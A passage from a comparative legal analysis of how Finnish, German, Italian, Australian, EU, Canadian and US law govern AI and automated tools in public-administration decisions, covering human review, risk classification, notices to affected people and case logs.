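That follows from the Act's definition, but it leaves the most ambiguous arrangement with the fewest specific duties. Suppose a registry uses a program to approve a permit for anyone over 18 who has paid the fee. The registry must write down the rules, plan its quality control, publish a deployment decision and keep records of how it resolved each case. It also uses a language model to draft 120 refusals a day for one officer, which gives her four minutes for each draft in an eight-hour day without breaks. As long as she reviews and approves the drafts,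 none of those duties applies to them, even though the model is far harder to check than the permit program.

It also matters whether the official or the software acts first. Finnish law allows an official to make the necessary judgements and then let software complete the case. At Customs, for instance, an official can assess a case and propose a decision, which software confirms if the customer accepts it or does not object in time. The official forms a view without seeing an automated answer. Automation bias becomes a problem when an officer receives a finished draft and so starts with the machine's answer. Finnish law regulates this arrangement much less.

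The Nordic Council of Ministers' report confirms that parliament left decision-support systems out of the reform. It adds that authorities may not use machine learning for fully automated decisions but could use it to some extent for support. An authority that may not let a model decide could therefore still use it by adding an officer's approval.

A court could limit this workaround. The Finnish definition requires a person to have reviewed and approved the decision, and an officer who approves a draft without opening it has arguably not reviewed it. The draft would then be an automated decision that fails the legal conditions. Under the EU court's reasoning in SCHUFA, a score or draft might also count as an automated decision if the officer relies heavily on it. The claimant would still have to find out how the officer worked, and the law does not specifically require a record of that.

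### Germany: no automated discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in the case.

The first condition makes the German rule stricter than the Finnish one. Finland's law gives all authorities a general permission, which they activate with a deployment decision, while a German authority needs permission in the law that governs the particular matter. Section 35a also has no allowance like Finland's for cases that officials always decide the same way. The office that accepts every hospital stay as "a valid reason" would find it much harder to justify its program in Germany.

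But section 35a covers only fully automated decisions. It does not apply if a program drafts a refusal and an official signs it, just as the Finnish rules do not apply to PRH's drafts.

### Schleswig-Holstein: three levels of automation

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, has a law that covers systems that assist as well as those that decide. Its IT-Einsatz-Gesetz (roughly, "IT Deployment Act") dates from March 2022 and applies to "data-driven" technology such as neural networks and machine learning. Finland's law, by contrast, regulates fixed-rule programs that decide alone.

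An authority must assign each system to one of three levels and state the level in a declaration. The committee text in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Drucksache 19/3635(neu)*, a document of the state parliament, defines them as follows:

| Level | What the system does | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Assistance | Selects relevant information and ranks the factors that matter | Chooses whether to use the system and whether to accept, reject or rerun its result |
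| 2: Delegation | Handles a certain task permanently and may decide in foreseeable situations | Can help when the system has a problem |
| 3: Autonomous decision | Solves problems by itself and may decide in unforeseeable situations | Does not need to help, but can change the decision |

Higher levels require stronger controls. At every level, the authority must disclose in its decision how far it used the technology and at which level. At levels 2 and 3, it must also tell people about a special "AI objection", and a written decision without a complete notice is void. An employee must take over if an applicant points to weighty circumstances that make automated processing unsuitable.

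A court can check whether a system meets the definition of level 1. In the benefits office with the strict rule for scores above 80, caseworkers cannot choose to ignore the score. If the score came from a machine-learning system, the office could hardly describe that system as level 1, even though a caseworker signs every letter. Under the Finnish definition, it matters only whether a person reviewed and approved the decision.

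However, the authority chooses the level itself, and level 1 has the lightest duties. An authority that wrongly declares its system level 1 also omits the notice about the AI objection, so the people affected may not realise they had this right.

The law bans the use of data-driven technology to issue decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgement. A decision that breaks this ban is void, and the authority may not use the information the system produced. Read literally, the ban has no exception for a level 1 system that only helps an employee. It also leaves little use for level 3 in individual cases, because an unforeseen situation usually calls for judgement.

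Making decisions void is a strong sanction, but it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a level 2 system grants a woman €300 a month and the authority forgets the notice. Her grant is void, so she may have to defend her right to money she received and spent in good faith. If the system had refused her claim, she would benefit, because the refusal would be void and her application still undecided. A better rule would let only the person affected rely on the missing notice.

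The levels are likely to stay the same for now. The state government's bill, *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2026), would rename the law and link it to the EU AI Act without changing the levels. Parliament sent the bill to committee on 19 March 2026 (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, minutes of the *115. Sitzung*, 2026). It was still pending on 2 July, when the digital policy association D64 (2026) published its comments.

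### Italy: AI may only support an official

In Italy, Article 14 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the result. Public bodies must also ensure that people can find out how the AI works and trace its use.

This is close to the Consiglio di Stato's 2019 requirement that a human be able to confirm or reject an algorithm's output. The new law is narrower in one respect, because it takes its definition of AI from the EU AI Act, which leaves out software that only applies rules written by people. The program that assigned Italian teachers to schools would therefore probably fall outside the new law's Article 14, although the court's conditions would still apply to it.

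Article 14 covers a case that Finland's law leaves out, the language model that drafts refusals for an officer. But it does not specify how much time, information or authority the officer must have. An Italian office could give her 120 drafts a day, with four minutes for each, and still describe the model as support. She would be solely responsible for every refusal, which comes close to putting Elish's moral crumple zone into law.

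### Australia: the computer's decision becomes an official's

Australian statutes often take the opposite approach. They let a computer decide, then use a deeming provision to attribute the decision to an office-holder. The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which the federal government's legislative drafters updated on 5 March 2026, says the usual wording is that the computer's decision "is taken to be made by the nominated person". That person is usually a minister or the head of a department or agency.

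Suppose a program rejects a woman's claim, and the statute treats this as a decision by the department's secretary. Legally, the secretary has refused the claim, even though the secretary has never heard of her. The woman can therefore use whatever rights of review the statute gives against the secretary's decisions. The department could not argue, as the tax office did in *Pintarich*, that nobody had reached a conclusion.

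The OPC's guidance requires express legal authority for any system that makes a decision under a statute. It also counts recommendations, summaries and data matching as automated decision-making, but does not require the same authority for them. An agency therefore needs express legal authority before its system can refuse a claim, but not necessarily before the system recommends a refusal that an official always accepts.

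The guidance doesn't ban agencies from automating discretionary decisions, but it tells them to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department first. It also warns that Senate committees will check whether a program would apply fixed criteria where the law requires someone to consider each case on its merits. Its examples of such judgements include whether a person is "fit and proper" and whether they have made reasonable efforts.

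Drafters must also consider what happens when a person replaces the computer's decision, including whether a claimant can have the new decision reviewed. The law on Australia's aged-care tool settled who was responsible for the program's decisions, but it did not let assessors correct them, even though assessors are the most likely to notice a mistake.

### Australia's NDIS bill and promised framework

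A government bill before Parliament in mid-2026 would extend automation to decisions that require judgement in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

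Many statutes give an official a power only if that official is "satisfied" of something, and it is unclear how a program could be satisfied. The NDIS bill includes states of mind, so the program's result would meet such a condition. A court could then no longer object that nobody was satisfied, and would have to look for another legal flaw.

Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, objects that this is especially worrying where people's most basic rights are at stake, and that automated decisions would be harder to review. The government can reasonably answer that a program would be more consistent than officials, who judge similar cases differently, but this helps only if the program judges well. A program that underestimates how much help people with a rare condition need will do so every time. Finland's and Germany's rules would not let it decide such cases alone.

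The government has also promised general rules, accepting the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework and for a body to monitor automated decisions. Progress has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ended in January 2025 and drew 41 submissions. In its survey of 20 people, 18 considered it very important to be able to ask for a review, and 17 said the same about having a person able to fix an error. These priorities match what went wrong in aged care, though 20 volunteers cannot represent the country.

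In mid-2026, the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on the framework, according to iTnews. Kate Chaney, the independent member of parliament who had criticised the aged-care tool, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September without waiting for the framework. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would require agencies to be open about where they use automation and would give people a right to fast review. In high-risk cases, a human would have to oversee the decision and be able to override it.

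The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney told Parliament the government had still implemented neither recommendation. She also dismissed the government's planned aged-care remedy because it covers only "clearly incorrect" results. The program that placed the man at level 3 applied its rules properly, so that remedy might not help him. Chaney's bill would deal with his problem more directly, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

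### A name on the decision

The main objection to all these laws is that a legislature can declare that a human decides without making it true. Under Italy's rule, the officer still has only four minutes for each draft. A deeming provision makes the secretary answerable for refusing the woman's claim, but the secretary knows no more about the claim than before.

The declarations still have practical value. If an Italian authority's records show that its officer approved 120 drafts in ten minutes, a claimant can argue that the authority breached Article 14, which requires a person to use the power to decide. She cannot make this argument under a deeming provision, because the computer may lawfully decide alone, but she also does not have to prove who read her file. She can argue directly about what was wrong with the refusal, which is a considerable advantage when the agency holds all the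 evidence.

It is easier to supply the missing knowledge than the missing judgement. An Australian statute could combine a deeming provision with Finland's duty to keep a record of the rules applied in each case. The secretary would still take no part in a decision made at two in the morning, but her staff could later find out that the program had counted a one-off insurance payment as monthly income, correct the woman's claim and look for others with the same mistake. This would work less well for a machine-learning system that makes evaluative judgements, since there may be no rule to find.

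A system's role can also change after a law has fixed it. Finnish Customs publishes a new deployment decision before it changes an automated process. But if an officer checks drafts carefully in January and approves them with barely a look by June, the written process has not changed, so there is nothing new to publish. A law could require authorities that rely on human approval to plant errors among the drafts each year and report how many their officers catch. If the officers missed most of the errors, the law could treat the drafts as automated decisions until the results improved.

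## Rules triggered by how much an output influences a decision

Finland's rules on automated decisions do not apply to a language model that drafts refusals for an officer to approve. A legislature can cover such systems by basing duties on how much an output influences the decision, regardless of who signs it. The EU AI Act does this for a list of sensitive uses. Canada's federal rules cover almost any system that helps an official decide, and the duties increase with the harm the decision could do. In the US, a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covers AI whose output is a main reason for a decision.

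If duties apply only to tools that strongly influence a decision, whoever classifies a tool has an incentive to understate its influence. A supplier could write that its program "recommends who should receive a home" or that it "organises applications for review", and both descriptions could fit the same software. Whether the duties apply can therefore depend on who writes the description and whether anybody checks it.

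### The EU AI Act: a list with an exemption

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including policing, migration and public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses is normally "high-risk" and has to meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. One listed use is evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits and services, which include housing assistance according to *Recital 58*.

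These requirements do not apply to systems missing from the list, however strongly they influence officials. Scoring tools for permits and licences are one example in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. According to the preamble, such tools can restrict people's rights if they are biased, but they are outside the high-risk category.

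Article 6(3) exempts some systems that are on the list. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, a listed system is not high-risk if it creates no "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The July amendment left this wording unchanged. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate:

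| The system is intended to | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improve the result of a completed human activity | Flagging a contradiction in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
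| Perform a preparatory task | Finding the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in a particular case |

Under the Act's second condition, a language model that makes a refusal letter clearer could be exempt if an official has already decided the claim and written the letter. If the model drafts the refusal before she has decided, its draft amounts to a recommendation rather than an improvement to work she has completed. In a listed area, such a model would probably be high-risk even if she reads every draft.

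The Commission published these guidelines for consultation in May 2026, and they are only its interpretation of the Act. It interprets the exemption narrowly. A provider (the company or body that develops a system) cannot make a system exempt "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Splitting a ranking program into several harmless-looking modules would not make it exempt either, because the Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

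Under an exception in Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so a claimant's fraud score counts, even if caseworkers hardly look at it. Merely grouping people by age does not necessarily count. The exception removes most of a provider's incentive to play down the influence of a score, but providers can still gain from playing down the influence of summaries, search tools and other systems that do not evaluate anyone.

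### Who decides that a tool is minor

The provider makes the assessment itself. Before selling the system or putting it into use, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why the use is on the list, which condition applies and why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

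The European Union kept the registration duty in July but deleted two items from the form. One was a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption. Outsiders can still see which condition a provider relies on, such as "preparatory task", but they have less information for disputing the claim.

The same amendment postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A housing office that installs a ranking program in 2026 and does not change it could therefore use it for almost four years before the duties apply.

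Under the AI Act, a provider classifies its system by its intended purpose, before any official has used it. The GDPR's test depends on whether somebody "draws strongly" on a score once the system is in use. The AI Act is therefore easier to apply in advance, but some of its exemptions depend on officials behaving as the provider expects.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for providers and public bodies, treats a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits official as exempt because the official "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. If she has 15 minutes per case and reads only the summaries, she breaks that instruction and the summaries replace the reports, but the provider's paperwork would look the same.

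The Commission is stricter about systems that select cases. It treats a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even though a person then investigates, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. On this view, having a civil servant review each flagged family would not have exempted the authorities behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal from the rules. A chatbot that tells an official an applicant's age may be exempt, but one that answers the official's legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk.

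### Canada: a low threshold and four levels

Whether Canada's rules apply depends much less on how much an output influences a decision. The 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system "used to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". It defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

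The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated the same day, keeps this broad approach. A system is covered if it "makes or supports decisions at any point in the decision-making process". This includes systems that produce summaries officers use to determine eligibility, a kind of tool that the European Commission would exempt.

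The directive also covers rule-based software if its rules replace or assist human judgement. It excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, or does clerical tasks, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every field. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the tax agency, the provinces or cities.

The directive covers systems from before April 2020 only if a department has significantly modified them. This limit may exclude Chinook, the program at issue in the Canadian visa cases. Chinook presents information to officers, which is the kind of assistance the directive covers, but the immigration department developed it in 2018, so whether the directive applies would depend on how much the department has changed it since.

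Once a system is covered, its duties depend on its impact. The department answers a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes in its May 2026 version. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points determines the level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
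| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points:

- Without the deduction: 90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is level III
- With the deduction: (90 × 0.85) ÷ 169 = 45%, which is level II

The 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV but allows software to decide alone at levels I and II. Good safeguards on paper could therefore allow the department to remove the official from the decision.

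Another weakness of the questionnaire is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that does not know how long the effects of a wrong refusal last would get a lower score than one that knows they last for years. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would give departments a reason to investigate.

As in the EU, the body that would benefit from a low classification fills in the form. But the department must publish the completed assessment, so an applicant's lawyer could at least compare the answers with what happened to her client.

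### The US memorandum: a principal basis

OMB issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls it and its 2024 predecessor "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures that agencies can follow. M-25-21 has a single category, "high-impact AI", where the 2024 memorandum had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety.

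AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect", according to the definition quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, notes that the areas covered include access to housing, and that agencies must test high-impact AI before using it and assess its impact. The OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) uses the same definition and requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

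"A principal basis" sets a higher threshold than material influence. Suppose an official reads a claimant's file, interviews him and asks a chatbot how the eligibility rules apply to his case. The European Commission would say that the chatbot materially influences her decision. An American agency could reasonably argue that the file and the interview were the principal basis. But the word "a" helps claimants, because a decision can have more than one principal basis, so an agency cannot avoid the rule just by naming another.

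The memorandum also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. An agency might argue that this exempts an AI assistant built into its office software, even when officials use it to summarise case files. The argument would be weak if the agency had set up the assistant specifically for that task.

### One housing program under three rules

Suppose a housing office has 20 homes and 400 applicants. A machine-learning program ranks the applicants by need, using their income, household size, health and current accommodation. An official reads the top 50 files and chooses 20 households. She may choose a household ranked well below another, and often does.

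The ranking is a determinative output for 350 of the 400 applicants (87.5%), because they cannot get a home however deserving the official would have found them. Her choices among the other 50 look independent, and an override rate based on those files would be high. The office can also truthfully say that an official made every allocation.

The table assumes that each set of rules binds the office, but the Canadian directive and the US memorandum apply to federal bodies and would not cover a city's housing office.

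| Rule | Is the program covered? | Fact that would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Yes, once the duties apply | Whether the program works out the ranking itself or only adds up points that people have set |
| Canadian directive | Yes | Whether the ranking involves judgement or only follows criteria in legislation |
| M-25-21 | Arguable, but probably yes | What happens to the 350 applicants whose files nobody reads |

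Under the AI Act, the number of files the official reads hardly matters. The European Commission gives a system that prioritises applicants for social housing as an example of high-risk AI. The office's program also profiles people by evaluating their health and economic situation, so its supplier could not use the exemption even if the official read all 400 files. The supplier's best argument would be that the program is not AI. That could succeed if the program only applied points chosen by a housing committee, such as ten for overcrowding and five for each child, because the Act does not cover such fixed-rule software.

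The same points table would probably still be covered in Canada, because the committee used its judgement to choose the numbers. The program would be out of scope if a regulation required the office to rank applicants strictly by application date. It makes sense to cover the committee's table, because a badly chosen number can push a family out of the top 50 as easily as a badly trained model can.

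The US test is the most open to argument. The agency could say that the official's own reading is the principal basis for choosing the 20 households, and that nobody has decided anything about the other 350, who remain on the waiting list. This is a good argument if another official reads those 350 files before the office allocates the homes, because the ranking has then affected only the order of reading. But if the office allocates the homes first, the ranking is the only reason those applicants missed out, and passing over a family for a home is at least an "action" with a significant effect.

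A blind second reading of the 50 files the official reads would show roughly whether the ranking changed her choices. The second official could also read a random sample of the other 350 applicants' files. If the second official would have put forward 2 applicants for a home from a sample of 70, there are probably about 10 such applicants among the 350, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

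### Should influence matter at all?

Measuring how much an output influences a decision takes effort. A rule could avoid this by depending only on what is at stake for the person affected. Any system that contributes to a decision about a home or an income would then trigger the duties, whether it ranks applicants or only corrects spelling.

*When is a Decision Automated* gives a reason to base rules on how much an output influences a decision. It observes that governments defend their systems by saying that the tool does not make the final decision, as the UK did with a visa algorithm, although a partly automated procedure can also violate fundamental rights. That defence would not work under a test based on influence. The result of the test would also stay the same if officials stopped checking outputs carefully, and applicants would not need evidence about what officials read.

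The usual objection is that such a rule would burden trivial tools. Suppose an agency uses 40 small programs in its benefits work to translate letters, convert scanned pages into text and route files to the right team. If each assessment takes three people two days, the agency spends 240 working days on them, more than one employee works in a year. It might stop using helpful tools. Or it might copy the same answers into every form, which would also make its assessment of the fraud score less careful.

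Even a small tool for a task that sounds purely clerical can do harm. A program that looks for duplicate housing applications might mistake a father and son with the same name and address for one person. Little can go wrong if it marks the second application for an official to check, but if it deletes the application, the son may lose his chance of a home. The Commission's draft makes a similar distinction for visa files, where a tool may mark duplicate attachments but loses the exemption if it hides documents.

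The work of assessing trivial tools is a good reason to exempt certain tasks, but not to let a provider or agency exempt a system by calling its influence small. Canada's approach is the better starting point, despite the faults in its questionnaire. It combines a low threshold, a short list of clerical exceptions and duties that rise with impact. An agency that wanted lighter duties because officials make the real choice could then be required to prove that they do with figures, starting with how many files the officials never open.

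## Notices, records and registers that state the system's role

Several laws require public bodies to disclose a system's role, either to the person concerned or to the public, because people cannot ask about a system if they do not know it took part in their case. Far fewer require the records that would show whether the disclosure is true. For example, an agency can report how many files its officials never opened only if its software records when they open them.

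### What a notice must tell the person

French law has one of the most specific duties. A public body that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must mention this in the decision. If the person asks, it must then disclose in intelligible form:

- the degree and manner in which the processing contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and their sources
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
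- the operations it carried out

Suppose a French benefits office refuses every claim with a fraud score above 80 unless a supervisor agrees to approve it. If a woman with a score of 82 asks how the score contributed to the decision, the office should tell her the score, the threshold and the rule about supervisors, not just that the score "supported the caseworker's decision". This duty to explain covers tools that assist an official as well as those that decide alone. However, under French law a missing notice makes a decision void only if the decision was fully automated, with no official taking part.

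University admissions are an exception to the French rules, because universities do not have to disclose to applicants the algorithms that help rank them. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council accepted this but required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it had used algorithms. Applicants therefore learn the system's general role but may not learn how it was used on their own application.

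Finland's notice covers less. Under section 53g of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority must state in its decision that software decided the matter and where the person can find the deployment decision, which put the procedure into use. The duty applies even if the authority issues no formal decision, according to *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö* (Vainio and Helin, 2023), a presentation by two Finnish ministries. In that case, the authority must give the person these details by the time the case ends, along with the information on which the outcome is based. A parliamentary committee accepted that authorities cannot always reliably predict which cases their software will decide, but still wanted them to tell people at the start that software might decide their case and how to reach a human.

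Section 53g does not apply when software only assists. If a language model drafts a refusal and an officer approves it, the applicant receives no notice under this section. She may wrongly conclude that no automation was involved, since other letters from the same authority do mention it.

Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a listed high-risk system to tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person demand a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

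Whether these two articles apply depends on how the provider classified the system. If the provider says that a program for summarising medical reports performs a "preparatory task", and the exemption holds, the claimant has no right under Article 86 to ask what the summary left out. The Act does not cover fixed-rule software, and the notice duty starts only in December 2027, along with the other duties for listed uses.

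### What an explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer's creditworthiness insufficient. The Court held that when a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the person affected can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data.

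The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because few people could understand it. If the company considers part of the information a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

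The suggestion about different data would help the woman whose one-off insurance payment a benefits program mistook for monthly income. She would see the mistake immediately if an office told her that the program had counted €3,100 a month and would have recommended approval at €1,600.

Such an explanation, however, describes only the program. The office can work out what the program would have recommended with the right income, but not what the caseworker would have done. The two answers are nearly the same if caseworkers almost always follow the program, but if they often depart from it, the woman also needs the caseworker's reasons. An explanation of a system's role therefore has to cover both the program and the caseworker, which is why Article 86's reference to the procedure is useful.

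### Australia's privacy-policy duty

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and many businesses must disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The OAIC, the country's privacy and freedom of information regulator, explains in its consultation document *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) that this requirement applies only if an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must also be likely to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and the program must use that person's data.

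The policy must then state what kinds of personal information the programs use, and list separately the kinds of decisions they make alone and those to which they contribute substantially. An agency therefore has to label each kind of decision as one or the other, which Australia's health department failed to do consistently with its aged-care program.

A program contributes "substantially" if it is a key factor in the human's decision. In the OAIC's example, a spreadsheet formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and the agency must disclose it if staff rely on the score to choose whom to help first. A formula that only calculates a caller's age from their date of birth does not count. The paper also describes an invented agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise aged-care applications and recommend who is eligible, while a human makes every final decision. The OAIC asked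 the public whether this use should count.

The OAIC announced its final guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, a tool can fall under the disclosure duty even with human approval. This depends on how much the official relies on the output, whether they can override it and how closely the program is built into the process. On that reading, the invented agency would probably have to disclose its chatbot. A summary with no recommendation would fall under the duty only if it substantially informed the decision.

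This definition is good, but the notice is weak. A privacy policy covers kinds of decisions, so a claimant cannot learn from it whether a program contributed to her own refusal. The new duty gives people no right to be told individually, to request more information or to contest the result. Western Australia's own law goes further. Since July 2026, it has required the bodies it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions, provide information on request and let them ask for human intervention.

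Two committees of the Law Society of New South Wales raised this weakness during the consultation. LSJ, the society's journal, reports that they wanted organisations to alert affected people promptly and in plain language. They also wanted people to know whether they could have a decision reviewed and by when. Putting this information in a refusal letter would help more than lengthening a privacy policy, because a claimant is far more likely to read the letter.

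| Rule | Does the person receive a notice? | Does it cover tools that only assist? | Can the person ask about the system's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes, if the decision is based on the processing | Yes |
| Finland, section 53g | Yes | No | The deployment decision gives a contact for questions |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the duty applies | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Yes, under Article 86 |
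| Australia's privacy duty | No, only a general policy | Yes, if the output is a key factor | No |

### Do agencies disclose what they use?

Australia also provides evidence of how agencies behave under an older duty. Its Freedom of Information Act already requires them to publish information about how they make decisions. In October 2025, the regulator searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, under 64 statutes in total. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, which Sparke Helmore's *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* dates to 21 January 2026, reports the results:

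- Four agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automated decision-making, but were not clear about how.
- Nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they used it.
- Ten did not mention it in the information they must publish.
- None had published a policy or guidelines on it.

An agency may have the authority to automate decisions and not use it, so these figures do not show that 19 agencies were hiding something. The OAIC looked for outside evidence, such as media articles, and found two agencies that were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. It could not tell whether the other 17 used automation, and it did not ask them. The review tested what a member of the public could discover with fairly simple searches, so this uncertainty is one of its findings. The OAIC recommends that every authorised agency state whether it uses automation, so that people no longer have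 to guess when an agency discloses nothing.

Under section 10 of the Australian Act, an agency must not disadvantage a person by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. Suppose an agency's program counts every payment as monthly income unless the claimant ticks a box marked "one-off", and the agency has not published this rule. A claimant who would have ticked the box had she known could argue that the agency must not apply the rule to her. This argument would be harder to make about a machine-learning system, because she would have to show which undisclosed pattern mattered and what she would have done differently.

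### What a case log must hold

A notice describes how a procedure is meant to work, but finding out what happened to one claim requires a record made at the time. In Finland, authorities must keep automated cases traceable for five years. This duty covers the rules applied and the stages that involved a person, but not what that person saw or how long they spent on the case. Vainio and Helin explain that an authority may choose how to comply, for example by storing the information with each case or reconstructing it on request.

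A log that could settle who decided needs more detail. Here is an invented entry for the woman's housing benefit claim:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | "Refuse": monthly income of €3,100 exceeds the limit of €2,000 |
| Version | Income rules 4.2, in use since 1 March |
| Data used | Wages of €1,600 and an insurance payment of €1,500, both treated as monthly |
| What the official saw | The recommendation and total income; the bank statement was available but unopened |
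| Time | Recommendation appeared at 10:02:10; official accepted it at 10:02:52 |
| Change and reason | None |
| Official | R. Novak, caseworker; needs a supervisor's agreement to approve |

The woman complains that she earns only €1,600 a month and asks who decided that she earns more. The refusal letter she received has Novak's name on it and describes the software as "information for our staff".

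With this log entry, the office can explain the refusal to her, where otherwise it could only reply that a caseworker had considered all the available information. The program added the insurance payment to her monthly income. Novak accepted the recommendation after 42 seconds without opening the bank statement, which would have shown that the payment was a one-off. The program's output therefore decided her claim, despite the description in the letter. The office can approve the claim, search for other refusals under version 4.2 that involved an insurance payment, and correct the rule. It should also reconsider its instructions, because Novak could not have approved the claim alone.

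Suppose Novak had instead opened the bank statement before the recommendation appeared, spent nine minutes on the file, written that the insurer seemed to pay every month, and then refused. Novak would still be wrong about the income, but the log would be good evidence that a person had made the mistake. The woman could answer Novak's reasoning directly, and the office would have less reason to look for a fault in the program.

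Recorded times can mislead. An official may leave a file open during lunch, while an experienced one may need only a minute for a claim that was clearly filed too late. Opening a document also does not prove that anybody read it. One entry of 42 seconds is therefore weak evidence by itself, though the unopened statement makes it stronger. Patterns across many cases are more reliable. If Novak accepted 90 recommendations in an hour, the average was 40 seconds each, and easy cases could not plausibly explain that pace if the files ran to 20 pages.

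Managers could also misuse such a log to rank caseworkers by speed, which would encourage the quick approvals the log is meant to reveal. An agency could reduce this risk by showing managers only team-level figures and opening individual entries only for complaints, appeals and audits.

Agencies need to keep a fuller record when they use language models. A fixed-rule program will normally give the same result again if the agency keeps the rules and the data. A language model may write a different summary the second time, so the agency has to save the text that the official saw, the model's version, its instructions and the documents it received. It should also save the official's edits. An asylum applicant could then check the interview transcript to see whether the summary left anything out.

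The records must also last long enough, unlike the Chinook material that Canada's immigration department deletes every day. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a dispute that reaches court. Those logs cover events in the system and may not show whether the official opened the file.

### A Dutch register and its reassuring label

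Registers are meant to inform people who have no case of their own, such as journalists and auditors. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the algorithm register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. One of them, Avola, applies written rules from welfare law to help caseworkers assess who is eligible for benefits. The city labels it high-risk but describes it as decision support, with the caseworker making the final decision.

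The researchers interviewed municipal staff and held workshops with staff, ombudsman's offices and civil society groups, eight people in all. They asked participants to draw the people, documents and complaint routes around Avola, and compared the drawings with the register entry. One participant from a civil society group pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. For example, caseworkers might be short of time or have to justify any departure from Avola to quality-control staff.

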